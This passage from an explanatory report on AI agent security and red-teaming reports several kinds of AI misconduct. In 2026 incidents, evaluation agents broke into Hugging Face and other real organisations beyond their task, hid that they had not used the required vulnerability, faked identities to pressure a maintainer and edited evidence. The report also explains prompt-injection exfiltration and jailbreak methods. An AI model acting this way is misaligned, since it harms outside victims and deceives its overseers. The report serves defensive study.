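Christodorescu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, explain why a second LLM makes a poor monitor. If the monitor refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and the programming agent Devin. The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot resembles the case of the email assistant. The attacker sends a message with a hidden prompt. When the user asks Copilot for a summary, Copilot follows the prompt, searches for private information, encodes it and puts it in a harmless-looking link. When the user clicks the link, the information is sent to the attacker.

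The attack violated three of the principles: least privilege, because summarising one message did not require a search for sensitive data; complete mediation, because nothing checked whether the user had authorised the search; and secure information flow, because private information went to an outside server. A monitor could have asked the user to approve the search or blocked links that contain encoded data. Neither defence depends on recognising the message as malicious. According to the paper, these defences would be incomplete, partly because nobody can list every safe web address.

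By the paper's count, all eleven attacks violated secure information flow and six violated least privilege. The classification is rough, since the discussion of an attack on the code editor Cursor lists four violated principles but the summary table marks only two. The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from reports by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, one of Christodorescu's co-authors, so the finding that every attack violated information flow may partly reflect the kind of attack Rehberger looks for. Christodorescu and colleagues also argue that the paper's principles could have prevented the attacks, but they did not build the defences and attack them.

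In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested existing protections in OpenClaw and three similar agents. Several protections failed, even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents, for example, ran their file-access checks with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, whereas an operating system would keep the two separate. Established operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws, but Pirch and colleagues consider some of the agents' capabilities insecure by design.

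A limit outside the model works only if it is built well. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. A hidden instruction could make Claude Code leak passwords through `ping`, because looking up the other computer's name sends that name across the internet, and the name can contain data. A similar gap in a shared software service helped OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

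### What a check on actions misses

A policy is hard to write for a task that nobody has fully specified. An Android developer can list the permissions an app needs because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent learns its task from a user's request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy allows access only to that page and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it may already have read an attacker's text. The system can clear everything the agent has read and start again, which is safe but loses useful information, or it can try to work out a new policy with any attacker's text still present.

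If the law firm asks the assistant to "sort out the lease on the Mill Road flat", the assistant might need to email a surveyor the firm has never used. A rule against emailing strangers would block that email as well as one to a thief. An LLM could write a policy for each request, but the policy would then depend on the kind of component that the monitor is supposed to control.

Tracking information is difficult for a similar reason. A system can label a contract as confidential and an email as coming from a stranger, but the model may draw on everything it reads to produce an output. To be safe, the system has to give each output the labels of all the inputs, and before long every document is labeled both confidential and untrusted.

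Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from telling an approved one too much. For example, an agent might send a restaurant's booking service medical details that belong in a health application. The researchers want to add checks that take context into account, but some would need a model's judgement, which would make those checks less predictable.

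The competition scenario with the contract deadline shows the same problem. An assistant may routinely mark emails as read and leave them out of summaries, so a monitor would have no obvious reason to flag either action. It also wouldn't flag a threatening letter sent to the right tenant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* limits its argument to actions and does not cover how to prevent false or flattering answers.

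### Testing as if the attacker were already in

David C says organisations should assume that prompt injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. Security testers can measure this kind of damage with assumed-breach testing, in which the organisation gives them initial access, such as an ordinary employee's account. This saves the time they would have spent breaking in and shows what would happen if the outer defences failed.

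For the email assistant, the foothold is the model's place in the system, so the tester calls the assistant's tools directly, with the same permissions and through the same monitor. Suppose the goal is to get a client's contract out of the firm. The tester finds that the search tool returns documents belonging to every client. The mail tool blocks messages to strangers, but the calendar tool sends invitations to any address, so the tester sends the contract out in the description of a meeting. After the developer closes that route, the tester looks for another.

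The tester also records how many documents were accessible and whether anyone noticed. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. An assumed-breach test can show whether those failed calls raise an alarm.

The test results do not depend on the wording of a prompt or on the model's version. If the mail tool cannot send a contract to a stranger, whatever the model outputs, a new jailbreak will not change that. The firm can also act on the results by restricting the calendar tool, even though it cannot retrain a commercial model to resist injection. However, the tester may overlook a route that an attacker later finds.

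Testers who do attack the model can also report their results by consequence. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks on its agent, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but it varied widely between tasks. A low success rate for stealing files may matter more to the firm than a high one for sending harmless emails.

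Assumed-breach testing can exaggerate the danger, because a skilled tester may combine tools in ways that a hijacked model could not. It can also miss harm that requires no tools. If the assistant can only summarise emails, a tester in the model's place has no tools to use and may report no way to steal a contract. A scammer could still plant a false statement in a summary that a lawyer relies on, and measuring how often this works requires testing the model itself.

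## How adversarial evaluation of a model works, and what its numbers mean

To find out how often a scammer could plant a false statement in the email assistant's summaries, evaluators have to attack the model repeatedly and judge what it writes. They can write the attacks by hand, draw the model into a long conversation, calculate an attack from the model's internal numbers, or have another model attack it. They usually report the result as an attack success rate, a percentage that is easy to misread.

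### Attacks by people and by programs

A tester who probes by hand writes a message, reads the reply and decides what to try next. This requires only ordinary access to the model, and the main resource it uses is people's time. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly run by AI companies. Crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the companies reported six or seven months of testing before release. Testers with little time tended to return to harms that were easy to produce, so more complicated ones may have gone untested. Experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail, sometimes on versions of the model without its safeguards.

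An attacker can spread a request over several messages, none of which looks alarming alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues found such strategies highly effective against a wide range of models. They take more work to test than single prompts because each attempt needs several messages and someone has to judge the whole exchange. Testing whole conversations can also reveal failures that involve no attacker. A user who mentions a bereavement in the first message might not talk about self-harm until the fifth, and a test that stops after one reply would miss how the chatbot responds.

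Testers who have a copy of the model can calculate an attack. A common method adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request. A program estimates which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, tries many of them, keeps the best and repeats. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a string of 20 tokens and tried 512 candidates in each of 250 rounds, 128,000 in all. Such a search can find strings that no person would think of, but it takes a lot of computing and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not provide. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often worked as well as such searches or better.

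The automated loop of attacker model, target and judge model needs no such access. After each reply, the attacker model revises its prompt based on the judge's score, until the judge reports a success or the loop reaches a set limit. Nguyen and colleagues used a small version with three separate lines of attack and up to three rounds in each, so the target gave at most nine replies per request.

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework, contains the parts for building such loops: sets of prompts, converters that rewrite a prompt (for example in another encoding), ready-made attack strategies, and scorers for text and images. To test the email assistant, an evaluator could set the goal of getting a threatening letter to a tenant, choose a strategy and a scorer, and have PyRIT run hundreds of conversations overnight. The software is free, but the evaluator must be able to write code. Bullwinkel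 and colleagues say their team used PyRIT to move from fully manual probing to red-teaming supported by automation, which lets them cover more risks and estimate how likely a failure is. They still want people to decide which risks matter and to define new kinds of harm.

CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and found that more than half of the tools that can run tests include AI scorers. None of those tools had built-in support for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI scores were.

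### Searching for failures and counting them

Red-teaming looks for failures nobody has described yet, while benchmarking measures how often a model fails in known ways. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they can only measure harms their designers thought of. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, red-teaming takes much more human effort but can discover new categories of harm, which evaluators can then turn into benchmarks.

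In one of Microsoft's red-teaming operations, testers suspected that an image generator was biased about gender, so they wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. The testers used judgement to choose prompts where a bias might appear, and repetition to measure how strong it was.

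Searching for failures and measuring how often they occur support different conclusions. As CSET points out, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. *Comparison requires valid measurement* accepts red-teaming as an "existence proof" and criticises only the use of its success rates to compare systems or attacks. Automation makes searching and measuring easy to confuse, because an evaluator can use PyRIT to look for a new failure or to run a fixed list of prompts, and both produce a percentage.

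### One per cent, a hundred times

Suppose an attack makes the email assistant write a threatening letter in 1% of attempts, and the result of one attempt does not affect the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt.

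| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defence cuts the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has the same 63% chance of succeeding at least once that 100 attempts gave before. The defence is still worth having, because the attacker has to do ten times as much work and the firm gets ten times as many chances to notice. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of practical security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

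A test with no successes only sets an upper limit on the true success rate. If the true rate were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Testers who see no successes in 300 attempts can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

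A malicious file that works once against the old FFmpeg library will normally work every time, so one attempt after the update is enough to show whether it still works. A model's behavior varies between attempts. If the developer retrains a model that threatened tenants 1% of the time and then sees no threats in 50 attempts, the retraining may have achieved nothing, because an unchanged model would pass the same test 60% of the time.

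Real attempts are often not independent. If a tester turns off the random choice of tokens, the model will usually give the same reply to the same prompt, so the tester learns no more from 100 attempts than from one. Attackers may do better than the formula predicts if they learn from failures, and will do worse if the provider blocks their accounts after ten attempts. Even 300 failures with one wording are little evidence that a different wording will fail.

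Requests also differ in difficulty, so trying each request once can give two models the same expected success rate even if one is far more exposed to a persistent attacker. Suppose evaluators test two models on 100 forbidden requests. On the first model, every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt. On the second, one request always works and the rest never do. Both have an expected success rate of 1%, but if evaluators try each request 100 times, about 63 requests will succeed at least once on the first model and only one will on the second.

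*Comparison requires valid measurement* reports an experiment in which researchers sent 100 harmful requests to two models from Meta's Llama 2 family, 49 times each, at various settings of the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, because some requests that had almost no chance of success at lower temperatures had a small chance at higher ones.

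### What counts as an attempt

Many papers define the attack success rate as the share of requests for which at least one attempt works, rather than the share of all attempts that work. The number of attempts allowed per request varies widely between papers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a 2023 paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival method that calculates attacks from the model's internals. The 2023 paper collected 392 replies to each request with its own method and only one with the rival. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The higher rate may therefore be due more to the number of attempts than to a better attack.

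Nguyen and colleagues showed that the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attack methods, one that keeps rewording a request and one that puts the request inside a fictional story. When the rewording method had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and the story method had one attempt, the rewording method won by 64% to 32%. With one search for the rewording method and five attempts for the story method, the story method won by 66% to 16%. The exact figures are uncertain because they tested only 50 requests on one small model and did not repeat the whole experiment.

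They also sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without using any attack. When they sent each request once, none succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times in the same words, at a common default temperature, an AI judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. A developer who tested each request once would have thought the model safe from plain requests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this result doesn't show how a current model would behave, but testing each request once could mislead a developer in the same way about any model that can answer the same request differently each time.

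### Judges that err

The success rate of one half in that experiment depends on how the replies are judged. Nguyen and colleagues also used keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and got 100%. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%. One of the researchers read the replies and counted successes for about 42% of the requests, by a standard the paper calls subjective. Some of the replies that passed the keyword test were incoherent text with a few words from the request.

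The judges disagreed even more about attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Keyword matching gave these attacks a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight attacks, while the AI judge gave them 2.7%, the lowest. Disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, but when the researchers looked at 50 replies from one model, they found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English.

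AI judges usually do better than keywords, though perhaps not by as much as evaluators assume. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four AI judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to harmful requests. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The test was unusually hard because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. But evaluators report the replies that a judge marks as harmful as successful attacks, so errors among them directly affect the published success rate.

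Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. If a model gives 100 harmless replies to each request, the judge will flag at least one reply for about 87% of requests (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and the model will appear to fail on those requests without having written anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because the judges were sometimes wrong even when almost all of them agreed. Requiring several flagged replies per request before counting a success did help.

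A judge can also distort a comparison between systems when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two systems each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. Suppose each system gives 100 replies. For the first system, the judge catches 45 of the 50 harmful replies and wrongly flags 15 of the 50 harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful replies is 60%. For the second, it catches 38 and wrongly flags 8, so the measured rate is 46%. A buyer comparing these rates would choose the second system, although the two are equally safe.

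An AI judge that misses harmful replies can make a model look safer than it is. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the replies could raise the share of harmful replies that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered replies to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful reply as safe. Evaluators can reduce the risk by having people label a sample of replies from each model and each type of attack. For specialised subjects, those people have to be experts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges good enough to identify hate speech but less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

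### Instructions, goals and the finished product

Success rates also depend on what evaluators tell the attacker to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each to the same attacker model, which produced 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't. Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions were to elicit physical harm in general, but 5.3% of the time when they named a particular poison. Changing the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under test.

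The results from Feffer, Qian and colleagues give good reason to publish the instructions behind a success rate, or at least describe them, along with the rate. They do not support the study's stronger conclusion that the rate is "uninterpretable" without those instructions. A difference of seven percentage points could reverse the order of two similar models, but it would not make a model that almost always refuses look like one that almost never does. Because the examples came with particular sets of instructions, other features of those instructions may explain part of the difference.

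Vague goals also make a success rate hard to interpret. *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticises a large study of jailbreaks whose "harmful" prompts included a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Only one of the study's ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade, yet the study reported a high success rate in this category as evidence against OpenAI's models. A law firm given a success rate for "harmful content" cannot tell whether the assistant will threaten its tenants or just answer questions that somebody found distasteful.

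A model's rate may also differ from the rate for a product built on it. The email assistant's filters may block attacks that worked on the bare model, but strangers can also attack the assistant through the emails they send, which a test through a chat window would not include. The firm can use the model's rate to decide what to test first, but it has to run the attacks again on the assistant.

Even a successful attack on the finished product may not show how much harm would follow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without finding out whether anyone could use it. In CSET's example, how much an LLM helps a cyberattacker depends partly on the network under attack, which a test of the model alone does not include.

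### What reviewers have found since 2024

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises and found little agreement about how to do them. The exercises differed in their goals, their teams and their access to the models, and many had threat models as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. Every exercise found problems, but none led a company to withhold a model. Examples of what the testers found were public for only three exercises, and the full cost was public for none. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as leaks of private data.

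Later reviews repeat much of this criticism. Participants in a CSET workshop in December 2024 agreed that red-teaming had no best practices. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the field still lacks a coherent theoretical foundation, although its practitioners broadly share the aim of covering every kind of harm a system could cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the choice of testers, their instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change the outcome. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that a success rate describes only one session and may not be reproducible, and suggests running the test several times to get a rough benchmark.

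The largest of these reviews, part of the 2026 study of instructions, covers 228 exercises and methods. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and some reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Practice therefore seems almost as inconsistent as it was in 2024. But researchers now have a much better idea of how much the instructions, the number of attempts and the judge affect results, because experiments have varied them while keeping other things the same.

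### Which of these methods security testers already use

Fuzzing is the conventional security method most like the automated loop. Feffer and colleagues describe methods that start from one prompt and keep changing it, at random or with guidance, until the model fails. A fuzzer does much the same with files. The automated loop detects failures with a judge model, which makes many mistakes, instead of a crash detector, which makes few. A fuzzer can also measure how much of a program's code its files have reached. Evaluators have no accepted equivalent for a model, so they cannot say how much of its behaviour they have tested.

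Probing a model by hand resembles the manual part of a penetration test, and a long manipulative conversation resembles the phone calls red teams make to help desks. Security testers are also used to attacks that rarely work. Someone who guesses passwords at random may need millions of attempts, which is why login pages lock an account after a few failures. The law firm could similarly limit how often an outsider's emails reach the assistant, but an attacker could still practise on the same commercial model elsewhere.

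Conventional security testers have less experience judging content, where they often lack a reliable test oracle and need human labels to check the judge against. They also rarely have to estimate how often one known attack works against an unchanged target, or decide how many failed attempts would show that a repair has worked. The methods for doing so come mainly from statistics and the social sciences. *Comparison requires valid measurement* draws on both and treats a success rate like the survival rate in a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would be unfair, and published comparisons of jailbreaks have made a similar mistake by comparing the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt.

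## Failures that involve no intruder

Security testing assumes an attacker and something worth protecting, usually the host's data, money or reputation. Even an automated test that tries to make a model write threatening letters has an attacker, the program that keeps rewording the request. But a chatbot can hurt its user when nobody intended any harm. A scammer can use a chatbot that works properly against someone who has never used it. An agent can break into another company's systems while trying to finish the job its developer set. Security methods cover some of these failures, but each kind fits them poorly in a different way.

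### Users who are not attacking anything

To find out how a chatbot responds to people in distress, Microsoft's testers played distressed users in long conversations with it. The scenarios included a user who had lost a loved one, one who wanted mental health advice, and one who spoke of self-harm. The team was also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for such tests. These set out what testers need to know to create a scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and grade the possible harm to the user by severity.

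Bullwinkel and colleagues record this test in the same scheme they use for break-ins, with the distressed user as the actor. They list the tactic as "Defense Evasion", which fits awkwardly because the term describes attackers trying to get past a system's protections, and a grieving user isn't trying to do that.

Setting priorities is a bigger problem than labelling. Security teams try to make attacks more trouble than they are worth, but this does not protect a user who gets a harmful reply by accident. That risk depends on how many users are in distress and what they naturally write. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, one in a thousand mentions self-harm in a given month, and the chatbot answers such messages badly 1% of the time. Ten people a month would then get a bad answer, and information about attackers would not help estimate that number. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful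 content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it than when an attacker extracts it, yet most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

Severity is also harder to agree on. Suppose a user writes that nothing has mattered since her mother died. One chatbot gives her a helpline number and ends the conversation. Another talks with her about her mother for an hour and never mentions a helpline. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about which reply is worse, and the same reply might help one user and hurt another. Security engineers argue about severity too, but they can usually demonstrate what an attacker gains from a flaw. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, testers who find a possibly harmful reply may not know how often it will recur or why the model produced it, and they need a detailed policy to decide whether it counts as harm.

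A clinician can say which replies are dangerous for a suicidal user, and neither a penetration tester nor an AI judge is a good substitute. Expertise can only partly settle other disputes about severity. Suppose that, in Microsoft's test of an image generator for gender bias, 45 of the 50 images for one prompt showed a female secretary. The true rate would probably lie between 79% and 96%, so the testers could be confident that the generator draws women more often than men for this role. (With 28 of 50, they could not rule out an even split.) But they can't work out the right share from the count. In many countries most secretaries are women, so a generator that matched the workforce would still draw mostly women, while one that drew equal numbers of men and women would avoid a stereotype but misrepresent the workforce. A sociologist can explain how each choice might affect viewers, but the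 developer has to choose between them.

What people consider harmful may also vary between countries. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the later stages of training. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people from different cultures to help design tests, because translating an English prompt does not show what people elsewhere would consider harmful.

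Security teams can therefore contribute their habits of planning, repeating and recording tests, but they have to drop the assumption of an attacker, which is central to their method. Safety engineers, who investigate accidents like the Therac-25 deaths, are used to working without that assumption, and the sociotechnical view includes the user in what they should examine.

### What a scammer gains from a model

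Microsoft's automated scam caller did involve a hostile actor. The testers got the model to cooperate by assuring it that nobody would be harmed, and they recorded its weak safety training as the fault. But the speech software that gave it a voice worked as intended, and the person called would not have been a user of either product. If the developer had never trained the model to refuse such requests, a penetration tester would have found no protection to break.

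Security professionals already face this problem with their own tools. Metasploit helps both criminals and testers exploit flaws, but nobody reports that as a vulnerability in Metasploit. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that PyRIT can also be used for good or bad purposes, since it can automatically jailbreak other companies' models.

The scam caller showed that someone could build such a system, but not that it would deceive more people than a call centre with a script. People who test for misuse therefore try to measure *uplift*, how much a model adds to what a person could do with other sources. Without that comparison, they would count it as a danger of the model when it repeated dangerous facts that anyone could find in a public library.

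The natural method is an experiment with a control group. Suppose 200 volunteers with no security training try to break into a practice server. All of them have a search engine, and half also have the model. If 20 people succeed without the model and 26 succeed with it, the measured uplift is six percentage points. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a six-point loss to an eighteen-point gain. The testers would need roughly 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of six points. For weapons or fraud, they also have to use a harmless substitute task, which may leave out the hardest part of the crime.

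The measured uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use. If the group can use a free model of similar ability, the new model will seem to add almost nothing. That is a fair answer for a developer deciding whether one more release matters. But if every developer compares its model with everyone else's, each can report negligible uplift while the models together make the crime much easier. Testers can avoid this by also comparing the model with what was available before any such models existed.

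A threat model is still useful against a scammer, because it describes who he is and what he lacks. A penetration test is much less useful, since he can use a legitimate account without breaking into the provider's servers. Testers need something closer to a clinical trial, with experts in the relevant field judging the results.

Evaluators often switch off a model's filters to measure the most it can do, because a low score could otherwise mean either that the model lacked the skill or that a filter had blocked it. In tests of hacking ability, this means giving very capable agents difficult targets and fewer restraints than customers' agents have. Several such tests went wrong in 2026.

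### Three disclosures from the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of text as proof. OpenAI had designed the environment to keep the agents apart and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which are programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, also took some part.

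OpenAI invited the chief scientist of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They had found a way to produce the flag without solving the task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got it.

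Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Under either explanation, the effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

The independent investigation found that agents had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part. Early reports had made the agents look more innocent. Four weeks before the investigation was published, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the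 agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs, across three incidents, had led to break-ins at three real organisations. In each exercise, the model's task was to find a flag held by a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment.

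The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but never stopped because of it. It reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

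The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, found a third set of cases the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

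Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's long attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a fair term for a system that fulfills a request by means the requester would have forbidden.

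From Hugging Face's point of view, there was an intruder. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face announced, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, that it had caught and contained the attack. Ordinary security monitoring can work even when defenders don't know who is behind an attack or why. It doesn't always succeed, since neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. It is harder to say what the developers could have found beforehand with security methods, when the possible attacker was the product they were testing.

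### What the settings explain and what they don't

A conventional review of settings and procedures could have found a good deal.

| Case | What a review could have found | What only a study of behaviour could show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning during this evaluation; supposedly separate agents could write to one shared service | Whether agents given impossible tasks would give up, and whether they would take orders from other agents |
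| Anthropic | An internet connection that the prompt said did not exist | Whether a model would stop after finding that its target was real |
| AISI | Broad internet access without live monitoring; errors in some task descriptions | Whether an agent would invent people to deceive a maintainer |

Anthropic's case is the closest to an ordinary configuration fault. Testing the network connections before the exercise would have revealed the open one. Anthropic considers the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend.

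OpenAI also had failures that any security department would recognise. It estimates that its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act. In late May, for example, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June an alert led responders to ExploitGym agents, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. But a review of settings would not have revealed everything, because the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the shared service. Finding those in advance would have taken the kind of vulnerability research that security testers do.

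In AISI's case, a reviewer would have pointed out the internet access and learned that it was deliberate. AISI wanted to measure what the models could really do, so it gave them the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

The settings do not explain why the models used these openings as they did. Some of AISI's agents had a faulty task description that made the exercise look impossible within its rules, which probably encouraged them to look elsewhere. But agents also went outside the task's scope in runs where they had everything they needed. All three of Anthropic's models received the same false statement about the internet, and only one stopped when it found a real target. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they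 are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

Evaluators can turn these incidents into tests. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An obvious test is to give an agent an impossible task and see whether it says so and stops. OpenAI has since built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This strongly supports testing whole systems, because the same model is far more dangerous in one setting than in another, and nobody could have worked out the size of that difference by reading the settings.

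Human red teams have rules of engagement, and clearer rules might have helped here too. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed to be told. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. But agents do not always follow written rules. ExploitGym's instructions specified which vulnerability an agent had to use, and many agents spent days looking for ways to hide that they had not used it.

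The same gap would appear in a law firm. Suppose a lawyer tells the email assistant to get a lease signed by Friday. A permission review shows that the assistant can write to the tenant. Someone has to give it the task many times and read its emails to find out whether it would pose as a bailiff to pressure the tenant into signing sooner.

Researchers studying a model's behaviour can also look for causes in its training. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced them. It says only that this may have contributed to the July attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such causes and to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The August investigation covered neither question, so the only detailed account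 of how the behaviour arose comes from OpenAI.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests lose value if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Software has done this for decades. Some malware looks for signs that it is running on an analyst's machine, such as a virtual computer or a lack of recent documents, and does nothing if it finds them. Volkswagen's diesel software detected emissions tests from clues such as a steering wheel that never turned.

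Investigators have found ways around software that behaves differently when it detects a test. Malware analysts fill their test machines with plausible files so that they look like ordinary computers, or find the check in the program and disable it. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's cars on the road, where the software turned down the emissions controls because it did not detect a test.

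In Anthropic's incidents, models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for part of a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the malicious package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

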